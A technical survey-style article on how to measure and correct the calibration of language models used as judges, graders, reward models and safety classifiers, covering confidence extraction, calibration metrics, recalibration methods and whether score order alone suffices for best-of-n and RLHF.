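# Calibration of language models used as judges, graders and reward models

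## What calibration means for a model that judges other models

Developers use large language models (LLMs) to mark the answers of other models because human marking is slow and expensive. A model in this role is an evaluator, and its confidence is the probability, explicit or implicit, that it assigns to its own verdict being right. An evaluator is calibrated if the verdicts it gives with confidence p are right a fraction p of the time. For example, about four in five of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence should be right.

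A judge's stated confidence matters because people act on it. A team might accept every verdict with confidence above 90% and send the rest to a human marker, a practice called selective evaluation. This saves work, but it is safe only if at least nine in ten of the accepted verdicts are right.

### Kinds of evaluator

An LLM judge is a language model prompted or fine-tuned to say which of two answers is better or how good a single answer is. The chat benchmark MT-Bench is an early and widely copied use. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reprints its prompt, which tells the model to compare two assistants' answers to the same question, ignore their order and length, explain its judgment briefly, and end with a code for the first answer, the second answer or a tie.

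A grader marks an answer against a reference solution or a rubric. In *Magis-Bench* (2026), four frontier models use official marking schemes to grade 23 LLMs' answers to 74 questions from Brazilian examinations for prospective judges. The grading costs roughly four to six dollars for each model and grader.

A reward model scores answers. It is trained on people's choices between two answers to the same prompt, and it learns to score the chosen answer higher than the rejected one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an optimiser then adjusts a language model so that its answers get higher scores. The scores can also be used for best-of-n, which means sampling n answers and keeping the one with the highest score.

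In mathematics, an outcome verifier estimates whether a finished solution is correct. Lambert traces the idea to the 2021 paper that introduced GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems, where the verifier predicted after every token (a word or piece of a word) whether the solution was correct. Developers use such verifiers to pick the most promising of many attempts. A process verifier scores a solution step by step, so a search program can abandon a line of reasoning as soon as one step scores badly.

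A safety classifier, or guard model, labels a prompt or a response as allowed or not allowed. Han, Rao and colleagues released WildGuard, an open guard model, in 2024. Before a chatbot replies, an operator can run a guard model on each message and block any it flags.

These kinds overlap. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang et al., 2024) notes that reward models can work as verifiers, and that a judge's preferences can guide training as a reward model's do.

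### Where the confidence comes from

A judge's reply is usually a bare "A" or "B", and the user has to get a probability out of it somehow. The cheapest source is the verdict token itself. Before it writes a token, a language model computes a score, or logit, for every candidate. If the logits for "A" and "B" are l_A and l_B, then

p(A) = exp(l_A) / (exp(l_A) + exp(l_B)),

and Tian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, take the larger of p(A) and p(B) as the confidence. This suits a judge that answers at once. It suits a judge that reasons first much less well, since by the time such a judge reaches the verdict token its own written reasoning has largely settled the matter. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, set aside correction methods that work on a single token's logits for this reason: a reasoning judge's output runs to many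 tokens.

The user can also ask the judge for its confidence. Tian and colleagues prompt the judge for the better output, a confidence score from 0 to 100 and an explanation in one reply.

A third source of confidence is repetition. Tian and colleagues have the judge make the same comparison ten times, at a temperature of 0.7 (a setting that lets the model's replies vary), and take the majority verdict. If seven of the ten replies agree, the confidence is 70%. With two options and ten samples, the confidence moves in steps of ten points and cannot fall below 50%. According to Radharapu and colleagues, methods of this sort take 10 to 20 times the compute of a single judgement.

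These ways of reading a judge's confidence can give quite different numbers for the same judge. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compares stated and token probabilities on 490 pairs of answers. When the judge's stated probability for the first answer was between 0.8 and 1.0, it averaged 0.88, and the first answer won 76% of the time. In the same range, the token probabilities averaged 0.98, and the first answer won 61% of the time. Calibration therefore depends on both the judge and how its confidence is read, so a result for one method may not hold for another.

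Many judges also lean towards an answer because of its position, whether first or second. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) runs each comparison in both orders and averages the two probabilities. If a judge gives an answer a probability of 0.9 when it comes first and 0.5 when it comes second, its averaged preference for that answer is 0.7.

Reward models need a different treatment, since a reward of 3.1 has no unit and no meaningful zero. The usual conversion is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for paired comparisons. If r_A and r_B are the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, the probability that a person prefers A is

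P(A over B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

The function σ is the sigmoid. The probability depends only on the gap between the rewards, as Lambert stresses. Rewards of 3.1 and 1.1 give a probability of 0.88, and so do rewards of 103.1 and 101.1. A gap of zero gives 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95.

The conversion is justified by training, which uses the same formula. The loss for each pair is −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which is 0.13 if the chosen answer scores 2 points higher than the rejected one and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. Minimising the average loss is maximum-likelihood fitting, and it pushes the predicted probabilities towards the rates at which people chose one answer over another. In principle, then, a trained reward model already gives a probability for each pair.

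Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, read the formula as the chance that a randomly drawn annotator prefers A. They note that this reading assumes that each answer has a fixed underlying value, that each annotator adds a personal bias to that value, and that the difference between an annotator's biases for two answers follows a logistic distribution. With a normal distribution, a gap of 1 would mean a probability of 0.84 instead of 0.73, although a model trained on that assumption would also learn somewhat different gaps. They also note that each answer typically appears in only one comparison, so nobody observes the preference rate for any pair, and the model has to infer it from other pairs that look similar.

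### Measuring it: a hundred verdicts

Suppose a judge has given 100 verdicts and someone has checked them all.

| Confidence | Verdicts | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 70 | 56 | 80% | 15 points |
| 60% | 30 | 18 | 60% | none |

At 60% the judge is calibrated. At 95% it is overconfident, meaning that its confidence exceeds the rate at which it is right.

The most common summary of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Verdicts are grouped into bins by confidence, and the ECE is the average absolute gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the bin's share of the verdicts. Here it is 0.70 × 0.15 + 0.30 × 0 = 0.105, where zero is perfect.

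The result depends on the choice of bins. If 27 of the 30 verdicts at 60% had been right instead of 18, two bins would give an ECE of 0.195, while a single bin holding all hundred verdicts would give 0.015, because the excess confidence in one group would nearly cancel the shortfall in the other. Radharapu and colleagues use ten bins of equal width, the common choice, but acknowledge this weakness and rely mainly on the Kuiper statistic, which uses no bins. To compute it, one goes through the verdicts in order of confidence, keeping a running total of outcome minus confidence. The statistic is the difference between the total's highest and lowest values.

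The Brier score, which also needs no bins, is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, with a right verdict coded as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A right verdict at 95% confidence adds 0.0025 to the sum and a wrong one adds 0.9025. At 60% confidence, they add 0.16 and 0.36. The sum over the hundred verdicts is 19.975, so the Brier score is about 0.20.

A second judge is right on the same 74 verdicts but attaches 74% confidence to every verdict, right or wrong. Its ECE is zero, but its confidence scores are useless for deciding which verdicts to check because they are all the same. The judge lacks discrimination, the ability to give right verdicts higher scores than wrong ones, whatever the absolute values. A common measure of discrimination is the chance that a randomly picked right verdict has a higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting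 as half. A third version of the judge attaches 80% where the first attached 95% and leaves the 60% verdicts unchanged.

| Judge | ECE | Brier score | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or 60% | 0.105 | 0.200 | 0.61 |
| Always 74% | 0 | 0.192 | 0.50 |
| 80% or 60% | 0 | 0.184 | 0.61 |

The judge that always reports the same confidence beats the original on ECE and the Brier score, but only the original lets a user pick out 70 verdicts that are 80% right. Tian and colleagues make the related criticism that the Brier score mixes calibration with the ability to separate cases. Recalibration fits a map from raw scores to probabilities on labelled examples, called the calibration set, and aims for a result like the third row. There, replacing 95% with 80% repaired the calibration and left discrimination unchanged. A map that keeps the order of the scores cannot raise discrimination, so a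 judge whose scores don't separate its good verdicts from its bad ones needs something other than recalibration.

A judge with a perfect ECE can still be miscalibrated on some kinds of verdict within a bin. Suppose that, of the 30 verdicts at 60%, 15 favoured the longer answer and 6 of these were right, while 15 favoured the shorter answer and 12 were right. The bin as a whole is still right 60% of the time, but the judge is overconfident by 20 points when it favours the longer answer and underconfident by 20 points when it favours the shorter one. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) treats biases of this kind as failures of multicalibration, a stricter standard that requires the errors to average zero within every such group at every level of confidence.

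Papers on LLM judges do not always distinguish calibration from discrimination, so readers have to check which one a paper measures. *PRECISE* (2026), which uses LLMs to rate search results, describes an ideally calibrated system as one that scores all relevant results near 1 and all irrelevant ones near 0. This mostly describes discrimination. A judge that gave every relevant result 0.9 and every irrelevant one 0.4 would separate them perfectly but still be badly calibrated, because none of the results it scored 0.4 would be relevant. The legal benchmark *Magis-Bench* calls its graders appropriately calibrated because they gave near-full marks to answers written using the official rubric. This is a sensible check, but it gives little evidence about intermediate marks. *PLawBench* (2026), also a legal benchmark, chose its grader by correlating the marks of three candidate models with those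 of three human experts, a test that a grader would pass even if it gave every answer ten points too many. Badshah and colleagues report calibration and discrimination separately, and Radharapu and colleagues warn that doing well on one does not imply doing well on the other.

### What counts as right

All these measures require a way to decide whether a verdict was right, and the method depends on the task. Arithmetic problems, programs and multiple-choice questions have answers that anyone can check. Essays and advice usually have no answer key, so a verdict on them counts as right when it agrees with the majority of human raters.

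JudgeBench uses the first standard. It contains 350 pairs of answers to hard questions in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and each pair has one correct answer and one subtly wrong one. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) contains 2,985 prompts on chat, safety and reasoning, each with a better and a worse answer that people have verified.

Tan and colleagues chose checkable answers because they distrust crowds on hard material, where raters short of time may favour an answer that is longer or merely sounds plausible. If 70% of raters prefer a flawed proof to a sound one, a judge that gives the flawed proof 0.7 is well calibrated to the raters and badly wrong about the mathematics. A checkable answer is either right or wrong, so 0.7 can only express the judge's uncertainty, but on a matter of taste it can also describe how people's preferences are split.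 *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* accordingly defines a judge's confidence as an estimate of the rate at which humans prefer the first answer. According to Lambert and colleagues, raters disagree so much that accuracy on some older preference test sets reaches a ceiling between 60 and 70%.

The comparison also depends on how a benchmark counts success. RewardBench records a win whenever the better answer gets the higher reward, so a gap of 0.01 counts the same as a gap of 10, and its headline accuracy doesn't measure calibration. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) partly addresses this with 102 prompts that have several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well on them if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one and the gap between correct and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the correct ones.

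JudgeBench runs each pair in both orders and counts contradictory verdicts as wrong, so a judge that tossed a coin each time would score 25%. If the confidence of a single reply is compared with this stricter accuracy, that judge will look overconfident even if it reports 50% on every pair. The benchmark is also small. With 350 verdicts spread evenly over ten bins, each bin holds 35, and an accuracy of 80% in a bin has a standard error of about seven points. ECE averages the absolute gaps between confidence and accuracy, so this noise tends to raise it, and a perfectly calibrated judge would still show an error of a few hundredths.

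Researchers who accept all these definitions still disagree about what to do with an evaluator's scores. The four main views are that the scores should be converted into true probabilities, that their order is enough, that the error rate above a chosen threshold is what matters, and that human disagreement changes the target for the scores.

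## The case for turning evaluator scores into probabilities

The user of a verdict has to decide whether to accept it, pay for a stronger judge to check it, or ask a person. If a judge scores two answers 8.1 and 7.4 out of ten, the user knows which answer it ranked higher but can't tell from the scores which of these to do. If the user also knows that the ranking has a 70% chance of being right, they can decide based on how bad a mistake would be and how much a check would cost. This is the main reason to convert evaluators' scores into probabilities.

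Radharapu and colleagues criticise current practice for treating all judgements as equally reliable. Users must then either trust every verdict or check every one by hand, which defeats the purpose of automation. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues made a similar case in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), before LLM judges existed. They argue that a network that diagnoses disease should refer the patient to a doctor when its confidence is low, and that users can combine good probability estimates with the outputs of other probabilistic models. Developers could also use a judge's probabilities to give doubtful verdicts less weight in training, or to decide how many solutions a model should attempt.

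### When a verdict deserves a review

Suppose a review costs c, an error that nobody catches costs E, and a verdict has probability p of being right. Accepting the verdict costs (1 − p)E on average and reviewing it costs c, so accepting is cheaper if

(1 − p)E < c, which is the same as p > 1 − c/E.

If a review counts as a loss of 1 and an error as a loss of 10, the user should accept a verdict without review only when its probability of being correct is above 90%. Accepting a verdict at 95% has an expected loss of 0.5, which is less than that of a review, while accepting one at 80% has an expected loss of 2. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) derives this rule for software that screens legal cases.

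The rule can give the wrong answer if p is wrong. Suppose a judge gives 10,000 verdicts in the same proportions as the hundred in the earlier example, with 7,000 at 95% confidence and 3,000 at 60%. The user accepts the 7,000, reviews the 3,000 and expects 350 errors among the accepted verdicts. But only 80% of the accepted verdicts are right, so 1,400 errors get through. These errors cost 14,000 instead of the expected 3,500, while reviewing all 7,000 verdicts would have cost 7,000. If the judge had reported 80% confidence for these verdicts, the rule would have sent them all to review.

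Here the judge's overconfidence changes the decision only if the threshold falls between 80% and 95%, which happens when an error costs between 5 and 20 times as much as a review. If errors cost less than that, the user should accept these verdicts anyway, and if they cost more, even a reported 95% is too low. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) makes the general point, for a version of the rule that Chow published in 1970, that the user needs to know only which side of the threshold a probability lies on. With a threshold of 0.8, for example, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision.

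The losses from errors and reviews vary between users, and a calibrated probability lets each user work out a threshold without collecting new labels. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) shows that even within a single task, each label needs its own threshold when the two kinds of error cause different losses. Suppose a safety classifier's operator loses 50 by letting a harmful message through, 5 by blocking a harmless one, and 1 by reviewing a message. The operator should accept the label "allowed" when its probability of being correct is above 98%, accept "not allowed" when that probability is above 80%, and review the other messages.

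Reviewers who can check only a fixed number of cases should choose those where a review prevents the largest expected loss. A verdict at 95% confidence whose error would cause a loss of 100 has an expected loss of 5, while one at 70% whose error would cause a loss of 10 has an expected loss of 3. Reviewers should check the first, even though the judge is more confident in it. A user who knew only the order of the confidences would have picked the second.

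Reviewers also make mistakes. If they leave a fraction r of verdicts wrong, the expected cost of a review is c + rE, and the threshold falls to 1 − r − c/E, as *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves. With the prices of 1 and 10 and r = 5%, the threshold falls from 90% to 85%.

Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, tried a 90% confidence gate with JEV, a current commercial judge that returns a probability for each label and no text. JEV costs about 4 cents per thousand judgements, against about 12 dollars for GPT-6 Astra. Of 4,850 judgements on three benchmarks, JEV had a confidence of at least 0.9 on 3,744. On these, JEV was right 94.7% of the time and GPT-6 94.4%, so paying for the stronger judge would not have improved accuracy. On the other 1,106, GPT-6 was right 75.0% of the time and JEV 67.7%.

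Above the gate, JEV was wrong on 1.8% of the RewardBench pairs and 5.7% of the JudgeBench pairs, well within the 10% that the rule allows at these prices. The error rate reached 7.9% on pairs where the worse answer was more elaborately written. On 200 general responses with no reference text, JEV agreed with the human labels only 53.5% of the time, yet its average confidence was 0.91. The gate would have accepted many verdicts there that were little better than chance.

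### Methods for correcting the scores

Temperature scaling is the simplest repair. Guo and colleagues proposed it for calibrating neural networks, and it divides every logit by a single number T, the temperature. For a judge choosing between A and B,

p(A) = σ((l_A − l_B) / T).

A temperature above 1 pulls the probabilities towards 50%, and one below 1 pushes them towards 0% or 100%. The user picks the temperature T that minimises the negative log-likelihood on a set of labelled verdicts, which is the average of −log of the probability given to the correct label. The larger logit stays larger, so no verdict changes. On an image-recognition network with 100 classes, Guo and colleagues cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% this way. A more flexible method with about 10,000 parameters overfitted the calibration set and raised the ECE to 25.5%.

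A single parameter is also sometimes not enough. On the hundred verdicts of the earlier example, the best temperature is about 2.1. It correctly lowers 95% to 80%, but it also lowers 60% to 55%, even though those verdicts were right 60% of the time.

Platt scaling (1999) adds a second parameter. It takes the log-odds of the confidence, z = log(p / (1 − p)), and fits σ(az + b) to the labelled verdicts by logistic regression. In the example, a = 0.39 and b = 0.25 give exactly 80% and 60%. The method needs no access to logits. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), for example, applies it to confidences that models state in words.

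The offset b matters most when an evaluator is confident and usually wrong, because temperature scaling can lower a confidence to 50% but no further. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) compares temperature scaling and Platt scaling on question answering. A small Llama model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.568 on one set of factual questions. Temperature scaling reduced it to 0.302 and Platt scaling to 0.008. On a multiple-choice test where the initial ECE was 0.176, both methods reduced it to below 0.03.

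More flexible maps need more labels. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases, and *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) finds that it overfits the combined verdicts of several LLM judges, which take only a few distinct values. The paper recommends Platt scaling when labels are scarce.

Even a one-parameter correction can make probabilities worse when it is fitted on a small calibration set. Li and colleagues fitted a temperature for JEV on each of their three benchmarks and got 0.65, 2.15 and 4.45. The first sharpened the probabilities and the other two softened them. On new items from the same benchmarks, the correction improved the log-likelihood on one and slightly worsened it on two. A correction that works on one task may also fail on another.

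Platt scaling can also produce probabilities that are well calibrated but nearly useless. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) tested several methods on LLMs that label text for researchers. Platt scaling and a related method often cut the calibration error from above 0.400 to below 0.030, but they squeezed the scores into a narrow band around the average accuracy. As with the judge that always reports 74%, a user following the review rule would then accept nearly everything or review nearly everything. Temperature scaling reduced the error less but kept the scores spread out.

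Unlike these methods, contextual calibration doesn't need labelled verdicts, because it corrects for the model's bias toward certain labels regardless of the input. The user gives the model an input with no content, such as a single space or "N/A", and records the probability of each label. For every real input, the user then divides each label's probability by the recorded one and rescales the results to add up to 1.

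Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested contextual calibration on safety classifiers in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. The method divides the probability of each label by the probability the model gives that label on an empty input, then rescales the results to sum to one. Llama-Guard gave "safe" a probability of 75.5% when the user's message was a single space. If it gives a real message 70% for "safe" and 30% for "unsafe", dividing yields 0.93 and 1.22, and rescaling gives "unsafe" 57%. Contextual calibration can therefore change verdicts, unlike temperature scaling. It lowered the average expected calibration error (ECE) for five of six guard models that classified users' prompts, though mostly by small amounts. When the models classified chatbots' replies, it raised the error for seven of nine, probably because the bias on an empty input is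 a poor estimate of the bias on a long exchange.

Other methods map an LLM's ratings to human ratings, using a model of how the two differ. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, assume that each answer has a hidden quality score that drives the human ratings. The LLM judge sees a stretched version of this score, shifted by features such as the answer's length. Fitting the model takes three steps:

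1. Get the judge's probability for each possible rating, from its token probabilities or from repeated samples (50 in their tests).
2. Find the hidden score for each answer that best reproduces those probabilities.
3. Fit a regression that predicts the human ratings from these scores and the chosen features.

With two possible ratings and no features, the regression reduces to Platt scaling. With more ratings, it also estimates where humans draw the line between, say, a 3 and a 4.

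Maia Polo and colleagues tested six judges on two sets of human ratings and fitted the model on 20 to 320 labels. Even without the features, it beat the judges' raw probabilities on accuracy, calibration and log-likelihood. An ordinary logistic regression on the raw probabilities also beat them, and the full model's advantage over that regression was clearest on one of the two sets. The features showed that all six judges rated long answers lower than people did, which a map that uses only the score can't correct. The estimates depend on the assumed relationship between judge and human ratings, and Maia Polo and colleagues say the method's main weakness is that this assumption may be wrong. Some developers instead train the evaluator itself to output a distribution over human ratings.

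### Reading confidence from inside the judge

In December 2025 Radharapu and colleagues proposed a way to estimate the confidence of judges that reason before their verdict, using less computation than repeated sampling. It uses a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the model's internal activations.

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Radharapu and colleagues took this vector at the last token of the judge's output, from a layer near the middle of the network (layer 32 for the 70-billion-parameter models). They trained a linear probe, with one weight for each entry of the vector, to predict whether the verdict was right (1) or wrong (0). They used the Brier score as the training loss and clipped the weighted sum to lie between 0 and 1. They left the judge unchanged, but its prompt asked it to express any doubts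 while reasoning, in case the probe could detect them.

The training data were 4,000 examples from Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a collection of answer pairs. Half came from tasks with checkable answers in knowledge, science, mathematics, coding and instruction following, and half from human preferences. The remaining examples, about 10,000, served for testing, as did JudgeBench and RewardBench, which the probes had never seen. The baselines were the judge's stated confidence and two similar methods based on agreement among ten samples. The ECE for Llama 70B was as follows, with majority voting standing for the sampling methods:

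| Test set | Stated confidence | Majority of ten | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, correctness | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.025 |
| PPE, human preference | 0.121 | 0.223 | 0.047 |
| JudgeBench | 0.145 | 0.224 | 0.077 |
| RewardBench | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.067 |

Results were broadly similar for five other judges of conventional design, from the Llama and Qwen families. The probes had the lowest ECE for all five on the correctness tasks and JudgeBench, although majority voting was slightly better for the two Qwen judges on human preferences. For GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, the probe instead had a higher ECE than the sampling methods on both the correctness tasks and JudgeBench.

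On RewardBench, stated confidence had a lower ECE than the probe for all eight judges in the study. RewardBench is easy, and the judges averaged 86% accuracy there, against 67% on JudgeBench. At those accuracies, a judge that reports 85% confidence on every verdict looks almost perfectly calibrated on RewardBench and 18 points overconfident on JudgeBench, though on both benchmarks its confidence is useless for telling correct verdicts from incorrect ones.

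The results for J1-Llama-8B, a small Llama model fine-tuned for judging, fit this explanation closely. Its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.007 on RewardBench, where it was right 84% of the time, and 0.263 on JudgeBench, where it was right 55% of the time. Its average confidence on RewardBench must have been within a point of 84%. If it was overconfident at every level on JudgeBench, its average confidence there was about 81%, so confidence fell by about three points between the two benchmarks while accuracy fell by almost 30.

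The probes erred in the other direction on RewardBench, giving easy verdicts too little confidence. They had learned from PPE, where the judges were right less often. Radharapu and colleagues defend this caution for medical, legal and financial uses, and the review rule partly supports them. If a review costs 1 and accepting a wrong verdict costs 10, an unnecessary review wastes at most 1, whereas accepting a verdict that needed a review can cost up to 9 more than reviewing it. In a separate test on Llama 70B, replacing the Brier loss with cross-entropy cut the probe's ECE on RewardBench from 0.120 to 0.065 but raised it on JudgeBench from 0.062 to 0.218. A developer who chose the loss using RewardBench alone would have picked cross-entropy, which was worse on the harder JudgeBench.

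The comparison also favours the probes because they learned from 4,000 labelled verdicts, while none of the three baselines used labels. Platt scaling of the stated confidence on the same labels would have been a fairer baseline, and it would work for commercial judges whose internal activations the user can't see. A probe may also need retraining whenever the judge's developer updates the model.

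The probes were also not much better than stated confidence at separating right verdicts from wrong ones. On JudgeBench, the probe roughly halved Llama 70B's calibration error, but discrimination was 0.581 with the probe and 0.580 with stated confidence. For Qwen 32B, discrimination rose from 0.692 with stated confidence to 0.712 with the probe.

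## The case that the order of the scores is enough

Developers often use evaluators only to choose between answers to the same prompt, which doesn't require probabilities. If a reward model gives three answers 0.4, 1.2 and 3.1, best-of-n returns the third. Dividing every reward by 100 leaves the third answer on top, and so does passing each one through the sigmoid, which gives 0.60, 0.77 and 0.96. On this view, a developer would do better to use labels to make the ranking more accurate than to recalibrate scores whose exact values nobody uses.

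### Uses that need only a ranking

Applying any strictly increasing function g to the scores keeps them in the same order. Best-of-n therefore returns the same answer whether it uses the score r or g(r). Beam search extends each of K partial solutions by several possible next steps, scores the results and keeps the best K, which are also the same under r and g(r). Pairwise accuracy doesn't change either, because it ignores the size of the gap between scores. The function can differ from prompt to prompt, because all three uses compare only answers to the same prompt.

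Temperature scaling preserves the order of the scores, as does Platt scaling when its slope is positive, so neither can improve best-of-n. Isotonic regression can make it worse, because its step function may give the same score to two answers whose raw scores differed.

In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) recalibrate process verifiers for mathematics, but they write that calibration is "not required" for ranking in best-of-n or beam search. They want calibrated probabilities for other purposes, such as deciding how many solutions to sample for each problem. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that a reward model that ranks every pair correctly is always optimal for best-of-n, however distorted its scores are.

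The way reward models learn also supports the argument. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) points out that the training data never determine the level of the rewards for a prompt, because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards. A ranking within a prompt doesn't depend on that level.

The argument assumes one score per answer, but process verifiers score each step, and those scores have to be combined. Suppose one solution has step scores of 0.90 and 0.90, and another has 0.99 and 0.80. The first has the higher average, 0.900 against 0.895. Converting the scores to log-odds keeps them in the same order, but the averages become 2.2 and 3.0, so the second solution ranks higher. Ranking solutions by their lowest step score avoids the problem, since the first solution then ranks higher on either scale.

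The order of the scores is enough only if the selection rule also always picks the highest-scoring answer. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) studies a variant that instead draws one of the n answers at random, with weights proportional to exp(r/λ), where r is the answer's score and λ is a setting that the user chooses. With two answers and λ = 1, the chances follow the Bradley-Terry formula, so the higher-scoring answer is drawn more often when the gap between the scores is 2 than when it is 1. Even when the rule always picks the highest score, the winner may be a bad answer that the evaluator overrates. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) shows that the result depends on the highest scores among right and wrong answers.

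### Training is sensitive to the gaps

Reinforcement learning is a harder test for this view. Developers usually train a model to raise its average reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is typically the model as it stood before this training. The penalty is β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average over the trained model's answers of log(π / π_ref), where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the trained and reference models give an answer. The optimum has a known form:

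π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

Here x is the prompt, y is an answer, and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. For two answers A and B to the same prompt, Z(x) cancels:

π*(A) / π*(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] · exp((r_A − r_B) / β).

If the reference model finds A and B equally likely and β = 1, a reward gap of 1 makes the trained model, at the optimum, produce A 2.7 times as often as B. A gap of 2 makes it 7.4 times as often, although the order of the scores is the same. Odds of 2.7 to 1 correspond to a probability of 0.73, which is also what the Bradley-Terry formula gives for a gap of 1. So if the reward model is calibrated, the trained model would choose A over B as often as people do.

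A defender of the ranking view can answer that developers tune β anyway. If a reward model doubles every gap between scores, doubling β restores the intended optimum exactly. This amounts to temperature scaling, and it needs no labelled verdicts if the developer chooses β by evaluating the trained model.

This answer fails if the overstatement varies by prompt. In the table, the correct gap is 1 on both prompts, but the gap between the reward model's scores is 2 on the first.

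| Prompt | Reported gap | Odds at β = 1 | Odds at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 |
| Second | 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 |

The correct odds are 2.7 to 1 for both prompts at β = 1. Raising β to 2 corrects the odds for the first prompt but makes the preference on the second too weak, and no single β gets both right. Adding the same amount to all the rewards for one prompt would not change the odds, because the amount cancels in the ratio.

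With a small enough β, the optimal policy puts nearly all its probability on the top-scoring answers, and the size of the gaps between scores matters less. At β = 0.1, a gap of 1 already gives odds of about 22,000 to 1, so widening the gap to 2 could hardly change the model's behaviour. But developers can't shrink β freely to make the gaps irrelevant, because the penalty stops the model from exploiting errors in the reward.

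The formula describes the end point of training, which real runs don't reach. Razin and colleagues studied how the gaps between scores affect the speed of training towards that point. They used a strong reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human judgement, and trained five weaker reward models on pairs that it had labelled. They made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between ArmoRM's scores without changing the order of the scores. They put all the rewards on a common scale and used each reward model to train a language model with 2.8 billion parameters.

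The sixth reward model ranked every pair correctly, while the other five were right on 59 to 66% of pairs of the language model's own answers. But the true reward, ArmoRM's score, rose much more slowly when the language model was trained with the sixth. The sixth model's rewards had a variance of 0.111 across the language model's answers to a prompt, compared with 0.314 to 0.630 for the others. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the variance raised to the power −1/3, because the gradient is close to zero when the reward is nearly flat. They argue that multiplying the rewards by a constant does not help because it also multiplies the noise in the estimated gradient. In preliminary runs, it did not change the trends.

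This result counts against the view that order is enough for training, but it gives little support for calibrating the gaps between scores. The experiment defined ArmoRM's unaltered scores as correct, yet one of the less accurate reward models raised the true reward faster in the first two epochs (passes through the training prompts). Inaccurate reward models lost their lead in longer runs, as the true reward levelled off sooner with them and sometimes fell. The experiment therefore shows that training speed depends on how widely the rewards are spread, which is separate from whether the spread is correct.

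### Replacing the reward with a rank

One response keeps only the order of the rewards and replaces their sizes with ranks. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, a paper from Google presented at the ICML conference, define the calibrated reward of an answer as the chance that it beats a fresh answer to the same prompt from the reference model:

C(x, y) = P(r(x, z) < r(x, y)) + ½ P(r(x, z) = r(x, y)), with z drawn from π_ref(· | x).

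An answer that outscores 80% of the reference model's answers gets 0.8, whether its raw reward was 3.1 or 103.1. The conversion keeps the order of the answers, and any strictly increasing transformation of the raw rewards leaves C unchanged. The transformation can differ between prompts, because C depends only on comparisons between answers to the same prompt. In the example with two prompts, doubling the gaps on the first would not change C, so the distortion that β couldn't repair disappears.

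Balashankar and colleagues also show that training on C gives the exact optimum when the objective is the trained model's win rate against the reference model, minus the KL penalty. The win rate is the chance that an answer from the trained model scores higher than one from the reference model. If exact ties are negligible, the values of C for the reference model's own answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for every prompt, so a given β has the same effect across prompts. At β = 0.1, for instance, the optimal model wins 90% of comparisons on each prompt, as judged by the reward model.

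This differs from calibration against human labels, which measures whether people prefer an answer as often as the evaluator predicts. C uses no human labels, and a value of 0.8 means only that the reward model ranks the answer above 80% of the alternatives. A reward model that systematically favoured false answers would still produce perfectly uniform values of C.

The two kinds of calibration can conflict. Suppose a prompt asks for a color of the rainbow, and a reference model names each of the seven equally often. A reward model scores them in steps of 0.01, so under the Bradley-Terry formula 51.5% of people prefer the highest-scoring color to the lowest. Training on the raw rewards with β = 0.1 would make the model favor the highest over the lowest by 1.8 to 1. But C runs from 0.07 for the lowest color to 0.93 for the highest, and training on it with the same β gives odds of about 5,000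 to 1. Ranking turns a negligible difference into a strong preference here because it removes true variation between prompts in the size of the score gaps, along with the false variation.

Balashankar and colleagues tested whether real reward models are calibrated in their sense. They drew 100 answers from the reference model for each of 10 random prompts about helpfulness, scored them and plotted each score against its rank. For a calibrated reward model, the points would lie on the diagonal. On most prompts they were far from it, and the distance varied with the prompt.

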